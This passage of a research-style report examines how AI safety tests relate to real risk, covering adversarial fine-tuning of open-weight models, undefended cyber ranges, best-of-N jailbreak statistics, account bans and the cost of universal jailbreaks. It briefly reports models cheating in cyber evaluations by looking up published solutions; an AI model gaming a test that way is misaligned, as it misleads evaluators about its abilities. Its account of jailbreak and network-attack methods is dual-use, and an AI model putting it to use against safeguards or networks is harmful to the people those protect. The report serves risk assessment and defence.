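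These experiments suggest that OpenAI's approach was well suited to finding abilities that gpt-oss already had, because it combined good data from the right subject with rewards for success. They provide much less evidence about what an attacker could add with better software or a longer training run.

### What developers did in 2026

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

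Meta's releases later that year show why such a test matters. In April, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model inside its Meta AI products. According to *Introducing Muse Spark*, the company tested the model before and after adding safety measures. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI. This argument relies on safeguards, which makes sense for a model that runs only on Meta's computers.

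In October, Meta released the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open, which let anyone run it without those safeguards. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the open version had additional safety training, showed "strong safeguards" and met the company's thresholds for release. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and recommends software for fine-tuning the model.

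Fine-tuning has repeatedly removed safety training, so a released model's strong safeguards are little evidence of what its users could turn it into. To argue convincingly that open weights are safe, a developer would have to show either that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after serious training, or that this training is too difficult for the people who might want to do it.

### How a ceiling ages

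People will be able to do more with gpt-oss over time, even though its weights will never change. Better agent software could fix the poor time management that held the model back in OpenAI's hacking tests. A seven-figure budget will buy more computing, and researchers will publish better training methods. Stronger models can help too. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a stronger model's harmless outputs can make the open model better at harmful tasks.

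The model's marginal risk tends to fall as better open-weight models appear, and several had appeared by December 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that its new open-weight model, Ergo, scored 65% on a set of unpublished coding tasks, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation. Muse Spark Open, released less than seven weeks earlier as the most capable American open-weight model, scored 28%. A model that leads in coding may not lead in biology, but a comparison with the open-weight models of mid-2025 is still of little use for estimating the risk a release would add today.

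The gpt-oss study's finding that the model adds little to what is already available becomes more likely to hold over time. Its finding that the model falls short of o3 becomes less likely to hold, because o3's scores are fixed and gpt-oss may still improve.

The developer of a closed model can repeat the test whenever tools improve noticeably, and add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result is bad. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI could undo a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025 but cannot recall gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs a safety margin large enough to cover years of improvements by other people, and nobody can reliably work out how large that is.

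Repeating the test on released weights is still worthwhile. If gpt-oss gained ten points in a year from better tools and training alone, the next developer would know that releasing a model five points below the danger level leaves too little margin. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues. If they do, developers will no longer be able to argue that those models are safe to release because they lack dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues suggest working on training methods that make models harder to misuse, and on making society better able to withstand biological and cyber attacks.

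## What do cyber tests without defenders say about defended networks?

Testers can also make an attacker unrealistically strong by giving it an easy target. Tests of how well an AI model can break into a computer network often do this by using a practice network that nobody is defending.

The capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI used on gpt-oss each test a narrow skill, while a cyber range tests a whole attack. In the ranges that UK AISI builds, the attacker must exploit a sequence of weaknesses in a simulated network of machines and services to reach a goal such as stealing particular data.

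A cyber range typically gives the model several advantages. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or find a way in. The tester tells it to attack and gives it an objective. The designers have planted weaknesses that lead to that objective, so a route certainly exists. Nobody tries to stop the model, and it loses nothing by setting off alerts. A real intruder might have some of these advantages, for example after buying a stolen password, but would rarely have all of them.

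### The Last Ones

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes the first complete solution of "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

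The institute concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. Because the range had no active defenders or common defensive tools, and didn't penalise the model for actions that would trigger alerts, the institute wrote that "we cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

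Even on the cyber range itself, 3 successes in 10 attempts mean the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Newer models and harder ranges

Later models soon did better. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute then tested an early version of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic published the institute's findings. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) followed in December.

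| Range | What it simulates | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, April version | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| | | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | | Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | A similar network to The Last Ones, with basic defences | Claude Opus 5 | Unsolved; 22 of 23 steps at best |
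| Zero Energy | A network with stronger security controls | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run |

Zero Energy lacks one of the usual aids to attackers, because its designers didn't deliberately plant a route to the goal. Both Astra models found their own routes without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

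### Too easy and too hard at once

A range makes an attack easier by leaving out defenders, but it also makes it harder by limiting what the attacker can spend. Let p be the success rate that real attackers would have with the same model on a defended network. The test then measures

p + e − l

where e is what the model gains from the easy conditions and l is what it loses from the limits. The result is an upper bound on p only if e is at least as large as l, and nobody has measured either one.

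Suppose a model solves an undefended range 30% of the time, and would solve it 90% of the time with a larger budget and better software around it. If defenders stopped two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, real attackers with those resources would succeed 30% of the time, matching the test result only by coincidence. If defenders stopped only one-third, the real rate would be 60%, twice the measured one. If they stopped nine-tenths, it would be 9%.

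The tests limit the attacker substantially. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens. UK AISI acknowledges that its shorter tests understate what models can do, because they allow only 2.5 million tokens and use a simple scaffold. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task must be before they start to fail. Real attackers can also take over when the model gets stuck, or give up on a difficult network and try an easier one.

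The missing defenders matter most in a long attack. If each of 32 steps has a chance q of alerting someone who then stops the attack, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − q)^32

which is 52% when q is 2%, 19% when q is 5%, and 3% when q is 10%. Real steps aren't equally risky or independent of one another, but the calculation shows how a fairly unreliable alarm could still stop most long attacks, provided that somebody responds to it.

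Faults in a test can also make a model's score too low or too high. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran Claude models on a commercial practice network with 27 hidden flags. Eight of ten runs with Opus 4.5 ended with at most one flag because connections dropped or tools froze. A run with Opus 4.6 reached 19 flags, but the researchers counted only 14 because the model had looked up published solutions. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

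### What success and failure still show

Success on an undefended range is good evidence that a model can attack similar, weakly defended networks when someone gives it access and tells it to. The limits on tokens and software strengthen this conclusion, because the model succeeded despite them. UK AISI builds weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords into its ranges, and many organisations have these same weaknesses, so this ability is worrying even if the model could never get past a good security team.

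If a model can't take over an undefended network, that can support the claim that it couldn't take over the same network with competent defenders, since adding them should make the network harder to attack. The containment argument applies here too, but only if the attacker has the same model, budget and software as in the test. A criminal group with ten times as many tokens might succeed.

Cooling Tower shows how quickly a claim of inability can become outdated. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't solve the range, but by May a newer version of the same model had solved it 3 times in 10. Even in April, the failure was little evidence of whether the model could attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. The failures of gpt-oss in hacking tests also mostly had little to do with security. Testers need to know why a model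 failed before they can say what it is unable to do.

Opus 5's failure on Doing Life is also weak evidence of inability. The model completed 22 of the 23 steps, and an intruder who gets that far may already have done serious damage.

### Putting some of the opposition back

RAND, an American research organisation, reached the limits of undefended tests in a different way. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused a set of capture-the-flag challenges that RAND had earlier given to people. Those participants had chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs itself, solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total. The person running it needed no real knowledge of hacking, though they sometimes had to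 deal with a frozen process.

The comparison shows that a test of people using chatbots soon became a poor guide to what novices could do. Both the models and the software around them had changed since 2025, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered more.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They add that attack-only tests leave out any help AI gives defenders. They also warn that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A success rate against one security team therefore isn't an upper bound for companies with less skilled teams.

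A cheaper option is to install defences but leave out human defenders. Doing Life has antivirus software on every machine, disables old protocols and requires machines to sign their network traffic. It records detections, but nobody acts on them. Testers could use these records to estimate where a defender would have intervened, but a model that isn't penalised for triggering alerts has little incentive to avoid them. The number of alerts may therefore exaggerate how easily defenders would catch a more careful attacker.

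Defenders also have to notice the attack. UK AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. The network of a company that relies on basic alerts may be more like an undefended range than the company thinks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading AI systems on networks whose machines had some defences, and found that the systems could alter their attack code to get past those defences.

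The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks in which monitoring responds to the intruder and simulated employees vary in alertness. Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of the nine challenges that Anthropic used, and Opus 5 solved 33.7%, although UK AISI had judged the two models about equally capable on its undefended ranges. The difference may come from something other than monitoring, such as Mythos 5's greater skill at turning software flaws into working attacks, but it gives some reason to doubt that undefended ranges correctly rank models by their ability to attack defended networks.

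Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks, success at network attacks rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra, while success at evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Testing on an undefended range could reveal the improvement in network attacks but not the lack of progress in evasion. But success on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% to 59%, so Astra was much better than Sol at complete attacks against responsive monitoring, despite scoring about the same on the separate evasion tasks. There were only 22 short tasks in total, which may be too few to measure evasion well.

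### The same network with and without defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks for an hour, first with no defenders and then against AI defenders with administrative access. The defenders protected one machine in some tests and all of them in others.

| Network | Flags captured with no defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
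|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine made little difference on the larger network because the attacker could use other machines with the same weaknesses. In one run the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender, which suggests that differences this small are due to chance.

On the larger network, the defenders got the zeros by making every server unreachable. A company could stop most intruders by disconnecting its servers, but its customers would lose access too. The researchers scored the defenders only on the flags they protected, with no penalty for shutting down services that a real security team would have to keep running. They also gave the defenders credit for flags that the attacker never reached. One defender on the larger network scored 33% for "defence success"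 although the attacker captured the same number of flags as it had without a defender.

The defenders also did most of their work before the attack got far. On the smaller network, they finished their first round of security fixes within 15 minutes, while the unopposed attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The experiment is therefore better evidence about securing a network in advance than about catching an intruder who is already inside.

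Two more complex exercises, built for professional and military training, gave the defender a 30-minute head start. In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender present and none with one. In a company scenario, Opus 4.6 as defender reduced the number of machines lost by 45% and slowed the attacker threefold. A smaller model defending the same company detected the attacker ten times sooner, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence.

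Most of the researchers work for a security company, and several others work for the firm that supplied these two exercises, so they have a commercial interest in showing that defended ranges are useful. Still, they report failures as well as successes. The effect of adding a defender ranged from nothing to complete prevention, so testers can't estimate a defended result by subtracting a standard amount from an undefended one.

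### Hardened software

OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking, "Critical", depends on success against well-protected targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Solving The Last Ones wouldn't show that a model meets either condition.

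In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical cyber threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra then broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests, which convinced OpenAI that the model had crossed the threshold. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges.

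The two teams may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have elicited better performance from the model. In the second case, Irregular's testing didn't find the best the model could do, and treating its result as an upper bound would have been a mistake.

The lack of defenders matters less in tests of finding software flaws. An attacker looking for flaws in a browser can download a copy and work on it for months on their own computer, and no security team will see the failed attempts. Defenders can notice only when the attacker uses a flaw against someone else's computer.

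## How are unlimited attempts and freedom from bans turned into a real attacker's costs?

Safeguard testers can usually try as often as they like without losing their accounts, and both affordances can raise success rates enormously. If each attempt has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5% in ten attempts, 63% in 200, and 99% in 1,000. A tester who makes 200 attempts could therefore report a 63% success rate for an attack that would work only 5% of the time for a customer whose account is banned after ten messages. To apply the tester's figure to the customer, a developer has to work out how many attempts the customer would get and what each would cost.

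### Why the simple formula goes wrong

The formula treats every request as equally hard, so it overstates how much repeated attempts help when some requests are harder than others. Suppose the 0.5% success rate is an average over 200 harmful requests. If one request succeeds every time and the other 199 never do, the success rate stays at 0.5% however often the attacker tries. If half the requests have a 1% chance per attempt and the rest have none, 200 attempts succeed on 43% of requests, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

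Estimating a separate rate for each request can cause the opposite error. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of failing in all 100 attempts, and a tester who saw no successes would record its rate as zero. But it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to avoid both errors. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the results of n attempts on each request. The share of requests on which N attempts would succeed is then about

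1 − (1 − S) · (n/N)^α

Here S is the share of requests that succeeded within n attempts, and α comes from the fitted curve. α is smaller when more requests have success rates close to zero. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Forecasts of the result of 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for forecasts based on each request's observed rate. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a test with one attempt per request would have made the attack that was weaker over 1,000 attempts look more dangerous. Random changes to letters and capitalisation began behind a specially trained attack program, overtook it by the fifteenth attempt, and reached 93% after 1,000, compared with the program's 75%.

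These forecasts assume that the failure rate keeps falling along a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that real success rates don't follow one cleanly, which is a reason not to extrapolate far beyond the number of attempts tested.

The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that sending a prompt 200 times amounts to one attempt if nothing in the prompt, the model or the defence varies at random. It recommends that testers report the share of replies that were distinct.

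Finally, the attacker has to recognise a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% when they informally reviewed the answers by hand. A hacker can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, but a novice with 200 different answers about a laboratory procedure may not be able to tell which is right.

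Such a novice needs an attack that works reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability by counting an attack as successful only if all k attempts work. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts works, but only a 0.1% chance that all ten do.

### Forecasting from a small test

Attackers can also vary the prompt, and a popular model may receive far more prompts than its developer could test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it will contain the harmful behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the paper forecasts the maximum probability for a larger set of prompts.

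They found that the logarithm of this maximum tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in 10^8 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has halved, so the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts is forecast to work once in 100 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in 10. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen none of them work.

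Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so a developer would have to add a margin to get an upper bound.

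Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts at deployment come from the same source as those in the test. But real attackers learn from their failures and change their approach. The method can therefore forecast the effect of many more attempts of the same kind, but not of a better attack that somebody thinks of later.

### When attempts are nearly free

After training gpt-oss for hacking, Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts it would need to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They fitted this formula to the measured results:

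1 − (1 − p)^(k^c)

Here k is the number of attempts, and c allows for the model repeating its own mistakes. If c is 1, the attempts are independent. If c were 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in isolation, such as one searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Similarly, someone who has downloaded a model's weights can retry a jailbreak thousands of times overnight and pay only for the computing, while each attempt by a customer of a closed model gives the developer another chance to notice.

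Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance q of getting the account banned, and otherwise nothing happens. The chance of succeeding before the ban, however long the customer keeps trying, is

p / (p + q)

If p is 0.5% and q is 2%, a customer with one account would have a 20% chance of succeeding, while a tester with unlimited attempts and no bans would eventually succeed. If the customer could open ten accounts and the developer didn't connect them, the chance would rise to 89%. The protection bans give therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account.

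### Charging testers for bans

Clymer and colleagues express the burden of bans on an attacker as time. Their safety case concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of harmful requests covering the help the novice would need. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to answer the requests, which they may reword, split into parts or take in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards).

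The developer tells the red teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score for each of these bans, which gives them a reason to avoid attracting attention. It doesn't enforce the bans, because that would leave the red teamers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic.

To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks.

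Each red teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. The developer combines and extends these curves to estimate E(r), the time a novice would spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

An "uplift model" converts this time into risk. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that a novice succeeds after spending t hours on the project with the unrestricted assistant, and let Q be the number of harmful requests the novice makes per hour. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

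p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )

Experts also estimate how many people attempt the project each year (a), how much damage a success does on average (D), and how long people are willing to keep trying, which a probability distribution f(t) describes. The yearly risk is

a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once with the safeguarded assistant and once for a world where the assistant was never released. The difference is the uplift, which is the risk that the release adds.

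### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a red teamer who is exempt from bans gets ten requests answered in 30 hours, and would otherwise have lost six accounts. If a new account takes five hours to get, the six bans would add another 30 hours, for a total of 60. Suppose also that the whole project would take a novice 200 hours with an unrestricted assistant and 600 hours with no assistant. With safeguards, it would take 200 + 60 = 260 hours.

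Now suppose that 100 people attempt the project each year, and that one in ten of those who keep going long enough will succeed.

| Situation | Hours needed | People who keep going that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 600 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 260 | 30 | 3 |
| Assistant with safeguards, after someone shares a jailbreak that takes two hours to use | 202 | About 40 | About 4 |

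The safeguards reduce the uplift only from 3.5 successes to 2.5, because the 60 hours spent on jailbreaking are few compared with the 400 hours that the assistant saves. The estimate also depends heavily on how long it takes to get an account. If a novice could buy one in half an hour, the six bans would add three hours instead of 30.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Clymer and colleagues design several parts of the test to overstate the risk. The red teamers are better at evading safeguards than the average novice, earn bonuses for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. They can choose the easiest requests, while a novice needs answers to particular requests in a particular order. They also learn how good each answer is, while a novice might lose weeks by relying on a wrong one.

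The uplift model itself makes assumptions that Clymer and colleagues say are partly false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. Some seem easy to break:

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| The test requests represent what novices need | Someone finds a route to harm that the experts missed |
| Novices ask for the same things, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They change their plans to rely on help that is easier to get |
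| A novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day | The novice uses an AI agent that can act on hundreds |
| The assistant only changes how long a project takes | It also makes success possible for people who could never have managed alone |
| The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are independent | News of a jailbreak attracts more people, who share what they learn |
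| Success takes at least two weeks of work | A more capable assistant makes a faster route possible |

Safeguards can also get weaker after release, so the developer keeps testing and commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, one that gets almost any request answered. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because projects that depend on the jailbreak still take time to finish. That would give the developer enough time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. But the three-month figure depends on their example parameters and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt such projects. If projects took only days, correcting the deployment within a month would be too slow.

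Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters". It is probably more useful for finding which numbers matter, such as the price of an account, than for producing a reliable risk estimate.

### How long safeguards hold out against experts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives some measurements of how long expert red teamers took to find a universal jailbreak. They found one for every system the institute had tested.

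| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| The same model, by type of request | 10 minutes for non-biological requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The 40-fold difference between the two models in the top row partly depends on what attackers already knew. On the older model, the experts found and applied a publicly known attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. On the newer one, they had to invent an attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". He attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in defences rather than to models becoming more capable.

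More recent results suggest that experts still need hours rather than weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The security company Penligent reports that the institute also found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, some within hours, and that OpenAI blocked those specific attacks before release.

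Hours of expert time don't include the computation needed to break a system, which security engineers call its "work factor". Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks by measuring how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 18 times as much computation as a set of ready-made jailbreak templates. Comparing the attacks by number of steps would hide this difference, because a single GCG step tests 128 candidate prompts. However, GCG took at most a few minutes per request on one high-end chip in these experiments, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a determined attacker.

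Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put the cost in dollars. They worked with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or hacking. In July 2026, they estimated these average costs of finding one:

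| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks among 500 attacks designed with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None | More than $14,000, if one exists | None |

The $14,000 figure applies only to someone who searches this way. Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, about 3 in 1,000 such attacks could still work, and the test did not include attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Skilled people who can adapt may find a jailbreak for much less, as the institute's results before the launch of GPT-5.6 suggest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what a jailbreak would sell for.

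### When one person's work serves everyone

The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took an expert seven hours. If so, expert hours are a cautious estimate of the time a novice working alone would need to discover a jailbreak, but not of the time a novice would need to use one that somebody else had discovered. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that software can apply automatically or a person can apply with almost no effort. One expert's seven hours of work could therefore save every later user seven hours or more.

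If enough people search for a universal jailbreak, at least one will probably find one, even if most fail. If 1,000 hobbyists each have a 0.5% chance of finding one in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. The developer's red team may be more skilled than any of these hobbyists and still take longer to find a jailbreak than the luckiest of them.

Automation also reduces the need for expertise. The random search by Timm and colleagues needed no expert to choose the combinations, although experts had built the toolkit. Expert guidance produced many more universal jailbreaks, but mostly in the areas where random search had already done well. A novice with a similar program might therefore find many of the same weaknesses, though less efficiently. Attackers can also try several models and use whichever is easiest to break, so the expert hours needed to break one model don't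 bound the effort needed to get the same help from another.

Clymer and colleagues try to account for attackers sharing jailbreaks by letting red teamers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. This makes the test more realistic, but only while the test is running.

Sharing a jailbreak can also make it stop working sooner, because the developer of a closed model may see it and fix the weakness. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours and pays people who report jailbreaks. A jailbreak that spreads privately may last much longer, and one for an open-weight model keeps working on every copy already downloaded. A novice's costs probably depend more on how long a jailbreak keeps working than on how long an expert took to find it, but the institute's figures in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars don't measure how long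 jailbreaks keep working.

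## Do these tests direct effort at the wrong threats?

Attackers who want to save time and money use the easiest attack that works. If a criminal can get malware out of a chatbot by claiming to be a security researcher, they have no reason to compute a gradient. A company that spent its safety budget testing against gradient attacks has then guarded against an attack nobody was going to use. Since long before chatbots, critics have argued that testing against an unrealistically strong attacker takes money and attention away from the attacks that actually happen, even if it gives a valid bound.

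### The case against

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so companies give low priority to the sophisticated attacks researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which anyone had used gradients. They also studied three cases from industry.

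A security company gave researchers data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages. Most of them looked unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks. So simple tricks can confuse a modern detector. It's less clear whether anyone was using gradients, because a fully successful gradient attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, keeping it out of the 9,000.

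Another case is Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The outer layers block attacks that rely on large numbers of queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model behind them. Spammers have to get past every layer, so an attack on the model alone reveals little about the whole system.

The remaining case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, the usual measure of what an attack requires, leaves out the attacker's working time. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, all from leading security conferences. Three gave a cost in money, and none accounted for human effort.

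Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a related complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* about the usual tests of image classifiers, in which the attacker may change a given image only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, but found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

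The usual test attacker is therefore too strong in one respect and too weak in another, because they can see the classifier's gradients but can't knock over a sign. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that used these rules. Even Carlini, who specialises in breaking such defences, asked in a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, whether there were any real attacks yet, and urged researchers to study real systems with realistic threat models.

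### When a defence costs more than the attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, published in 2025, compare the cost of attacks with the cost of preventing them. A classifier trained to resist attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to the robust classifier. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. If all errors cost the same, the robust classifier is better only when

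z < p · A

If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, it's worth giving up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. This ignores the computation needed for training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times as much for a robust model.

The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs c times as much, the same comparison gives

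z < c · p · A / (1 − p + c · p)

If c is 100 and 1% of inputs are still attacks, the limit rises from 0.95 points to about 48, so almost any robust classifier would be worth having. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit falls back to about 0.94 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, but they put the probability of white-box attacks at roughly zero, based on their own judgement. The argument for leaving such attacks out depends heavily on that estimate.

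Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, and for most of them they recommend remedies other than a robust model. In one case, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think requiring people to register in person would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser.

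Anyone with a copy of the antivirus program Cylance, however, could take it apart, find the text it associated with harmless files, and add that text to malware. Raff and colleagues say robust machine learning was one of the only workable remedies against this attack. They find it most useful after a data theft, or when attackers can examine their own copy of the model, as they always can with open-weight language models.

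### What misdirected effort costs

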